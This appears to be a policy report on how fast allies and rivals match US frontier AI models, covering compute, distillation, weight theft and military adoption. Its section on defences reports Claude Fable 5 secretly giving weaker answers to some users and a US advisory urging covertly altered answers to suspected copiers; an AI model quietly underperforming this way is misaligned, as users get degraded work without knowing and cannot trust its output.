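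This limit also depends on Chinese developers, who could stop publishing their models' weights. How quickly allies caught up would then depend on their own developers, and public scores suggest that they are slower. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the version of the index used in Epoch AI's comparison of countries. DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier, scored 139.3. These are old models and the margin of error for Mistral's score is wide, but it would be optimistic to assume that Europe could quickly replace Chinese models.

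Woodward and Rogoyski judge that open-weight models are a more capable hedge than people assume, but also a more politically exposed one. A power company that would use Kimi to write a website may not want it in its grid control systems. That company may have to wait for an acceptable replacement from an American or European developer, so the lag it faces is much longer than any in the table.

### Computing power and efficiency

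A rival can match an old capability by using as much computing power as the leader did or finding a way to use less. The American advantage in computing power is large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

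More efficient algorithms reduce this advantage over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 600 units of computing power to train today would take about 100 next year and 17 the year after.

These two figures give a rough prediction of how long a follower takes to match a leader's model. Suppose the follower has a fraction r of the computing power that the leader used for the model. After t years, better algorithms let the follower do 6ᵗ times as much with that computing power, so it catches up when r × 6ᵗ = 1, which takes ln(1/r) ÷ ln 6 years.

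| Follower's computing power, relative to the leader's | Where the ratio comes from | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Horinger compared with Colossus 2 | 18 months |
| 11 percent | Parrack's estimate for China and the United States | 15 months |
| 29 percent | Parrack's example of two leading laboratories | 8 months |
| 50 percent | Invented for comparison | 5 months |

The 18-month wait in the first row is two to four times as long as the lags Epoch AI and AISI measured. The main reason is probably that 7 percent is the wrong ratio to use. It compares two single sites, but neither country trains all its models at one site, and a developer does not need a whole site for one model. The 29 percent ratio compares companies and gives a wait much closer to the measured lags.

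The calculation also assumes that the follower gets no additional chips, learns new methods as fast as everyone else, and gets no help from the leader's own model, for example through distillation. If the follower doubled its computing power every year, the wait at 7 percent would fall from 18 months to 13. The wait would be longer if the leader kept its best methods secret.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 9 percent of its estimate for GPT-5. At that ratio, the formula predicts a wait of 16 months, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 after less than six. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure "speculative", so the true ratio may be quite different. Distillation and tuning to public benchmarks could each explain part of why Kimi K2.5 came close sooner than predicted. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training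 on American models. But analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for China's progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave another reason to expect short lags. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, could do 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. That is expensive, but large Chinese companies could plausibly afford it.

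Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It may matter more for discovering a method than for reproducing it once others know it works.

Computing power also determines how many people can use a model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* says restrictions on China's access to chips helped produce a seven-month American lead. It adds that DeepSeek's low prices hardly mattered because the company lacked the computing power to serve large numbers of customers. This is less of a problem for an ally with its own data centres, which can download the weights and serve its own users.

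The number of developers trying to catch up also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. An ally needs only one of them to succeed. Suppose each developer takes between 4 and 12 months to match a given model, with every time in that range equally likely. A single developer would take 8 months on average, but if five worked independently, the first would finish after an average of 5.3 months. The actual gain from having more developers is probably smaller, because they learn from one another and compete for the same scarce chips. Still, the failure of one Chinese company would do little to protect an American lead.

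### Why a developer's lead outlasts its models

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that individual models lose their position within months, but the lead of the company behind them fades much more slowly. Short catch-up lags therefore may not rule out a lasting advantage.

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from many developers and can switch between them by changing a line of code. One study used its weekly data to follow 62 models that were near the frontier at release. The study measured each model's share of all spending on the marketplace four weeks after it arrived, when customers had had time to adopt it. Twelve weeks later, the typical model had lost half of that share, and after a year it had lost 96 percent.

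Customers left because better models had come out. The old models had not become worse, and their prices had hardly changed. About four-fifths of the lost share went to newer models from other companies. A frontier model lost half its share in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but there was no measurable decline in translation. This fits the idea that some tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model makes little difference.

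Zhang and colleagues then found that after a release put a developer ahead of its main rivals, its lead in capability shrank by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year, so half of it was gone after 12 to 17 months. The extra revenue showed no measurable decline within a year, because the developer's later models sustained it. The data, methods and infrastructure behind one good model help produce the next.

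These results describe buyers who can switch easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts are missing from the data and probably change models more slowly. A model that has lost 96 percent of its share can still do everything it did on its first day, so lost revenue doesn't measure lost usefulness. The study also measures leads between companies, not countries.

The slower catch-up figure is the relevant one when a developer keeps renewing its lead with new models. Suppose a developer is 8 points ahead on some index. Without another breakthrough, it would still be 4 or 5 points ahead a year later, although few customers would be using the model that first gave it the lead. To stay 8 points ahead, it would have to regain 3 or 4 points a year. A country with several such developers can stay ahead for years even though rivals match each of its models within months.

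Such a lead is expensive to maintain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that at least three-quarters of what developers spend on new models only replaces value that competitors have destroyed. An ally that receives every model sixteen weeks after its release avoids most of that expense, but its software companies would typically start with a model that had already lost half its early share of customers' spending.

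## Copying, theft and leaks

A follower can catch up sooner by training on the answers of the leader's model, stealing its weights, or learning the methods behind it from papers and former employees. Stolen weights are the most useful, but answers are much easier to get because the developer sells them.

### What a model can learn from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner leads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

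In the original version of distillation, the student model learned from the teacher model's probabilities. If the question was the capital of Australia, the teacher might give Canberra 95 percent and Sydney 4 percent, and the student would learn from both numbers. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the word "Canberra". Companies that copy such models therefore collect a large number of those models' answers and train their own models to predict the text. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better description of this practice.

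Copiers especially want the teacher's written reasoning, since it shows the student how to reach an answer. Many American developers hide it for that reason. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two other uses of a teacher: cleaning errors out of training data and grading the student's work. Suppose the student makes many attempts to convert a large program into another programming language. The teacher judges which attempts work, and the copier trains the student on those. The student improves even though the teacher never wrote a solution.

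Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation could also help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the collected exchanges contained little about either. The new model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it was trained to copy.

Distillation cannot copy the whole model, though. Toner explains that it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training. The copier still needs its own good starting model and the computing power to train and run it. It also doesn't learn how the original developer built the model, so it has to start collecting outputs again when a better one comes out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's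 release. MiniMax still had to wait for that release. Distillation can shorten a follower's catch-up lag, but is much less likely to put the follower ahead.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

Distillation is routine when the original model's owner agrees to it. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the AI industry's own safety body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. In July, President Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios similarly praised legitimate distillation and condemned covert copying on an industrial scale, in a statement quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

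On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used services that resell access. Anthropic said it could identify each company with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own platforms. In September it named seven companies, and most of the numbers it gave were far larger than in February.

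| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
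| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No number given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No number given; bought transcripts from data vendors |

If these figures are right, DeepSeek sent about 860,000 requests a day in July, several times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. The figures come from a competitor with an interest in tighter controls, and outsiders cannot check them. They also cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies.

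Some of the exchanges began with the Chinese companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some of its customers' requests. The forwarding also sent secrets to the United States. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded camera surveillance of a person in Chengdu. Another user's requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database. An ally that runs Kimi on its own machines avoids this risk, but one that uses Moonshot's servers can't be sure which company will receive its files.

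The US government has gone further than Anthropic. In July the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the charge in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies named six companies and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

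There is little public evidence about Kimi K3. Because of the June directive, customers could use Fable for only about 18 days between its release and Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. That is long enough to collect material for the last stages of training, but probably not for much more. Anthropic's September account mostly connects Moonshot with the older Opus models, and it attributes the attempt on Fable to Zhipu. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, about seven months after R1 came out.

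China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as lacking "any actual evidence" in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and said many American companies distil Chinese models too. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the dispute as a new round of technology controls. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT.

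### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The three agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner accepts that the companies benefit from distillation, but thinks it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese engineers and other forms of theft.

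In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, the computer scientist Elbaum (2026) argues that Chinese companies lack the computing power for the trial and error needed to discover new capabilities themselves. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power, and China has about 15 percent. Elbaum therefore concludes that distillation very probably accounts for a significant part of Chinese companies' progress, but grants that the share is hard to determine. The argument's weakness is that better algorithms also save computing power, and they spread without distillation.

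CNAS argues that Chinese AI companies, which compete in a harsh market, would hardly spend so much effort on distillation if it didn't help them. It also cites Chinese researchers who have spoken of a reliance on shortcuts, and notes that China has few firms selling the expert-made training data that American developers buy. This is good evidence that distillation is worth its cost. But that cost may be small compared with the cost of training a model, so the benefit could be small too.

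CNAS also points to the volume of copied material. It cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of R1's training where a model imitates good solutions. CNAS concludes that the copied material would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even if it were divided among the three companies.

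That overstates the case. An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times DeepSeek's figure, or about one order of magnitude. The shares were also very unequal, and DeepSeek had fewer than 1 percent of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, that comes to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it needed for that one stage of R1. The same rate would give Alibaba 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens from its 151 million exchanges, which is a very large amount of training data. The argument from volume was therefore weak for DeepSeek in February but is strong for Alibaba now.

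The timing does not fit the strongest claims well. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from another Washington think tank, estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the American lead over China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. The agencies date the copying campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the campaigns or just as they began, and the lead widened for most of the following year. It might have widened more without distillation. SCSP warns that a narrowing gap does not establish its cause.

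A direct test would show how much distillation has helped Chinese models, but nobody outside the companies can run it. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. They have neither the model nor the data. Comparing the strengths of Chinese and American models doesn't help much either. Chinese models are closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but this could mean either that their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or that they focused their limited resources on the skills customers pay for.

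American companies might gain less than they hope even if they could stop the copying completely. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some laboratories, mainly the independent ones, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. If demand for training data grew, Chinese suppliers would emerge to meet it. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, adds that the best open-weight models are now strong enough for developers to train other models on their outputs. Developers can download these open-weight models, so no American company can cut off access to them.

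A developer in an allied country such as France or South Korea can also learn from a Chinese open-weight model, where the licence allows it, and so benefit from whatever its developer distilled from Claude. But distillation shortens the American lead over an ally only when Washington or a developer denies that ally access for longer than a copier needs to catch up. If ending distillation lengthened China's lag from six months to eight, an ally due to receive the American model after eight weeks would still receive it then.

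### Defences, and Fable 5's hidden limits

Developers can make copying harder by spotting the copiers and by making the answers less useful to them. A single request for a data analysis is ordinary, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on that request from hundreds of linked accounts. It tries to trace such accounts to a company and then bans the whole group. It also demands proof of identity from users it finds suspicious. To limit what copiers can use, Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text.

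These measures have had some effect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Protecting one developer's model may therefore not protect the country's lead if a competitor offers a model that is nearly as good.

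Models can also be copied through cloud providers. Amazon, for instance, promises customers of its AI service that it will not share their requests or the answers with the companies that make the models. CNAS points out that this may prevent a developer from noticing that a customer is copying its model. An allied ministry would want the same promise before entering confidential papers.

In June Anthropic tried having Fable 5 give weaker answers, without telling users, to requests for help with building frontier AI, such as the systems for training a large model. Willison (2026) quotes the description of this measure in Fable 5's system card, the safety document released with the model. The hidden limits were for people developing rival models by ordinary means, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic handled suspected distillation separately and openly,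 though press accounts sometimes confuse the two measures.

The practice infuriated researchers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Lambert called it "appalling" and that the former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* dates the correction to within 48 hours of the release. Users who trigger the limit now see that the older Opus 4.8 is answering.

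Hidden limits would have been a serious problem for allies. An engineer at the French developer Mistral could have paid for the newest model and received something weaker, with no way to tell. Even the visible limits make access hard to measure. Several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

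Three months after Anthropic's apology, the American agencies recommended something similar in an advisory. They told AI companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers, so that the copied material is worth less. This would work well if companies could reliably identify copiers, but even an accurate filter can flag more honest customers than copiers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a filter catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest accounts. It would flag 99 copiers and 999 honest customers. Those customers could complain about a limit they can see, but if the company secretly alters their answers, they get bad answers and may act on them.

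### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all its capabilities without needing the research team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that, by Toner's estimate, go into training it. Nobody can later cut off the thief's access or see what the model is doing, and the thief can remove its safeguards. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, so Toner considers it difficult but possible to steal one unnoticed.

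A thief would still need a data centre to run the model. A few hundred suitable chips would be enough to use it for spying or finding software flaws, but not to offer it to a whole economy. DeepSeek's shortage of computing power, which limits how many customers it can serve, would also limit its use of a stolen Claude.

The thief also would not learn from the weights how to build the next model. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the follower gained 4 points a month from its own research and stayed 30 points behind. A theft cuts that gap to zero, but the gap grows back to about 15 points after three months and 28 after a year. If the stolen model makes the thief's own researchers more productive, so that they gain 6 points a month instead of 4, the gap settles at 20 points and the theft does lasting damage to the lead.

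Unreleased models are therefore the biggest worry. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from about spring 2025, argues that they are the best targets because some help to automate AI research. A thief could also distil a stolen model in private, producing smaller versions that need fewer chips. The theft would put the adversary ahead of America's allies, who have no access until the developer releases the model, and perhaps ahead of most American agencies.

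Each of the thefts that Toner lists could help a competitor, but the competitor would still have to train a model. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage for taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

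Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone posted them online within about a week. Glasswing's members cannot leak Mythos this way, because they use it over the network and never hold its weights.

Toner also cites a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five levels of security according to the attacker that each should be able to stop:

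1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' highest-priority operations.

RAND found that developers could improve many things immediately, but that resisting the best attackers would take years of large investment. A year later, The Cipher Brief reported that some experts thought no commercial product could yet protect an internet-connected system from a determined state. Defenders now have better tools, including Mythos itself, but so do attackers. If Mythos really broke into most American classified systems in the test reported in June, few companies are likely to be at the fifth level.

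### Methods that spread through papers and people

Even perfect security for model weights would not keep a leader's methods secret. Toner notes that a valuable training trick may fit in one sentence, and that researchers often take such knowledge to their next employer.

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist in the US Army, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that a country cannot hoard ideas in AI. He compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can control enriched uranium. AI chips are sold around the world, and the ideas behind AI spread in far more detail. One server for research papers received about 12,500 AI submissions in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. When ideas spread this widely, the advantage goes to whoever has the chips, engineers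 and organisation to use a new one first.

Dotterrer's best example is R1. DeepSeek was short of chips and built the model by combining techniques from Western research with its own work. Nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. Stricter American visa rules or employment contracts would have made little difference to them.

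But several of his other examples are old. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and researchers described chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. Leading American developers now say much less about how they train their models. If a company keeps a new method secret for six months, its rivals can still discover it or hire someone who knows it, but they get it later than if the company had published it immediately.

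The movement of staff also favours the United States over China. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Allies may do better, because their citizens can work for American companies with less suspicion and take what they learn home. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in 2023, but it has not caught up with the American companies. This suggests that know-how without enough chips and money closes only part of the gap.

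### Whether allied access causes leaks

Every additional customer gives copiers another account to imitate or steal. Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one operation, and most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Copiers can hide more easily among real customers, so selling Claude widely in Asia probably helped Moonshot. But this doesn't mean Singaporean or Japanese companies passed anything on. Anthropic attributes every distillation campaign in its February and September reports to a Chinese company, and the resellers involved also used credentials stolen from legitimate customers.

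The known cases give little reason to think allies are more careless than Americans. The intruders and thieves on Toner's list all took their material from companies in the United States. A small group in a private online forum reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model, when all eleven named launch partners were American. People who get in that way can use the model until the developer notices, but they do not obtain the weights. The White House reportedly suspected that SK Telecom had links with China, but that does not show that the company leaked anything.

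Restricting access seems to deter copiers. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, while copiers were sending millions of requests to its public models. Vetting probably matters more here than users' nationality. A copier would find it much harder to hide behind a Japanese power company's verified account, with a known purpose and a usage limit, than behind an anonymous account in California.

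Secrecy costs developers money, because a model that no outsider can query earns nothing. Customers soon move on to newer models, so a developer that keeps a model private at first loses its best months of sales. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive use of important new models before the public gets them, and proposes an "overmatch premium" to compensate the developers. Taxpayers would then replace the revenue from customers, including allied ones.

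Governments could also give allies a model on closed networks, as the Pentagon already does for its own staff. Distillation would become much harder, because people on the public internet could not send the model questions. But if the network is in the ally's own country, the weights have to be stored there too, which gives thieves another place to steal them from. For most allied users, vetted access through the developer's own servers is safer, because it exposes some of the model's answers but not its weights.

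## Whether institutions can use a model before the next one arrives

A software company can start using a new model on the day of its release by changing a line of code. An army or a ministry first has to buy the model, check that it is secure, install it on its own network, connect it to its records, train staff and change its procedures. If these steps take longer than the time between releases, officials will always be using an old model, even in the country that built the new one.

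### From purchase to working use

The US military waited most of a year for its version of ChatGPT. The Pentagon gets commercial AI mainly through GenAI.mil, a portal for sensitive but unclassified work, which opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials said then that ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok would soon follow, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon announced its partnership with OpenAI on 9 February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected a launch in early July. ChatGPT went live on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement.

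Claude never reached the portal, because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on what the military would be allowed to use it for. In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's measures against the company were "illegal and baseless", but by then the Pentagon had turned to other suppliers.

A purchased model still needs security approval, a process that a former defence official calls "arduous" in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The agency that runs the Pentagon's networks builds a separate environment for the model, while the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Staff also have to find the computing power, record what each user may see, and gather the data the model will need.

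The versions of ChatGPT and Grok that went live in August are cleared for sensitive unclassified data, but secret and top-secret networks require separate approvals. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to bring several companies' AI onto those networks. Breaking Defense reported that eight companies' models now had approval, but DefenseScoop (2026) found it unclear whether all eight did. The date of a contract can therefore be a poor guide to when anyone starts using the model.

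Installing the model may be the quickest step. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secret networks, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping models is simple. Rebuilding everything around the model takes longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

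Connecting the model to data can take much longer. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave its branches 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data (Department of War, 2026). A May 2021 memorandum had already required them to keep such catalogues.

Training and new procedures come last. A Pentagon task force has been reworking routines in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on writing software with AI took effect on 8 September, four years after the first popular AI coding assistant came out.

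People try models once they are on the portal. GenAI.mil had a million users within two months and almost 1.7 million by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of the 3 million people the portal is meant for, but it doesn't show how many have changed the way they work.

The Pentagon wants to deploy new AI models much faster. Its January strategy set a target for how soon after public release the latest models should be deployed, which Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts with the long wait for GPT-4. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that approval for secret networks has already become quicker, though that claim comes from companies that sell to the Pentagon.

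| Model and user | What the period covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's top-secret government cloud | Making the model available there | 18 months |
| Newer suppliers on secret and top-secret US networks | Joining the network, by the companies' account | Under 3 months, compared with 18 or more before |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | Agreement to launch | Nearly 9 months |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Announcement to launch | Nearly 7 months |
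| Mythos 5 at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | End of US export controls to first tests | 2 to 3 months |
| Pentagon target for the latest models | Public release to deployment | 30 days |

ENISA's figure may include delays caused by Anthropic or Washington, and testing is only an early step in adopting a model. Still, the Pentagon's seven months for ChatGPT is longer than the five months that EU institutions waited for Mythos. An allied ministry with quick procedures could have been using ChatGPT for routine paperwork well before it appeared on the US military's main portal. It is harder for an allied army to put an American model on its own secret network, because it must go through similar checks and also get permission from the developer, and perhaps Washington, to keep the weights there.

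An institution falls further behind if it can work on only one approval at a time. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and each approval takes six months. An agency that starts approving every model at release will always be three releases behind. If it handles one model at a time, it will be three behind on the day it approves a model and five behind just before it approves the next. The agency would do better to approve the environment once and then add each new version after a short check. The 30-day target is more realistic for new versions from an existing supplier than for a supplier's first model.

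### What NSPM-11 concedes

On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that gives the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence units 120 days to review and update their procurement. They are to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce.

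Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls this phrase a tacit admission that secrecy rules and slow purchasing have left the military's tools behind those available to the public. In February, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A student in France could therefore choose among more of the leading models than an American analyst working on those systems.

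But parts of the US government get models before the public does. The NSA was using Mythos while most of the world could not, and it helps run the preview set up by the June executive order. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by August the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The United States can thus be ahead of its allies in hacking and codebreaking even while its supply officers are behind a French logistics company in using AI.

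The 120 days ended on 3 October. By then, officials were also supposed to have a training curriculum, standard test methods and a way to exchange data and models between networks. It is unclear whether agencies met the procurement deadline, and the memorandum does not require them to publish the changes. The Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI in October, but it concerned Trump's orders on "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

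Even full compliance would not remove the main source of delay, because the memorandum also requires rigorous testing. Small Wars Journal notes that more speed has historically meant less accountability, and vice versa. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, finds that the memorandum mostly continues Biden-era policy. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, stresses that standards for reliable AI are only as good as the government's ability to verify them. Building that ability takes specialists and computing power that agencies also need in order to use the models.

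### Why adoption may matter more than invention

Horowitz had already argued in the 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but its navy mostly used carriers to support battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to fight with them as the main weapon.

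Frontier models are cheap for a state compared with aircraft carriers, so reorganising to use them is probably a larger obstacle than paying for them. That helps small, flexible allies. But Horowitz also argues that the harder an innovation is to adopt, the longer the first successful adopter stays ahead. Slow institutions therefore make it less valuable to get a model first, but more valuable to be the first to reorganise around one.

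Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take decades to spread, and Ding argues that the country that adopts them most widely gains the most. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook its rivals by using new machine tools throughout its industry, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. On this view, an ally that trains many competent users of last year's model could gain more than a country where a few experts have this year's.

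JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting on rapid adoption, cheap models that are "good enough", and AI in physical machines. An ally can copy the Chinese approach with American models. Some US partners already seem to be ahead of the United States in civilian adoption. Stanford's AI Index, as cited by The Cipher Brief, puts it at 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 28 percent in the United States.

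The same article, published this year, calls America's lead of a few months over China "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. It gives no source for "years", and the quicker approvals in 2026 make the claim doubtful for office work, though it is more convincing for combat. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, says in the article that most military AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system commanders trust. They need clean data, clear authority and connections to old systems, none of which comes with a better model.

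### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the speed gained from AI remains through the later stages of a job. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each started using AI tools. They compared each of these developers with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because many people with no recorded AI use in the current year were probably using it privately.

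The tools came in three generations. The first completes a line as the programmer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the programmer, and the third works alone on an assigned task. Developers who adopted all three produced far more code, but the effect shrank at each stage towards a finished product:

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
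| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The first generation of tools had already raised releases by 10 percent and the second by a further 20 percent, a combined 32 percent (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32), so the newest tools seem to have added almost nothing to releases.

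Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weight for both inputs, shows how strong this limit is:

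**Finished software = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × people⁻³)^(−1/3)**

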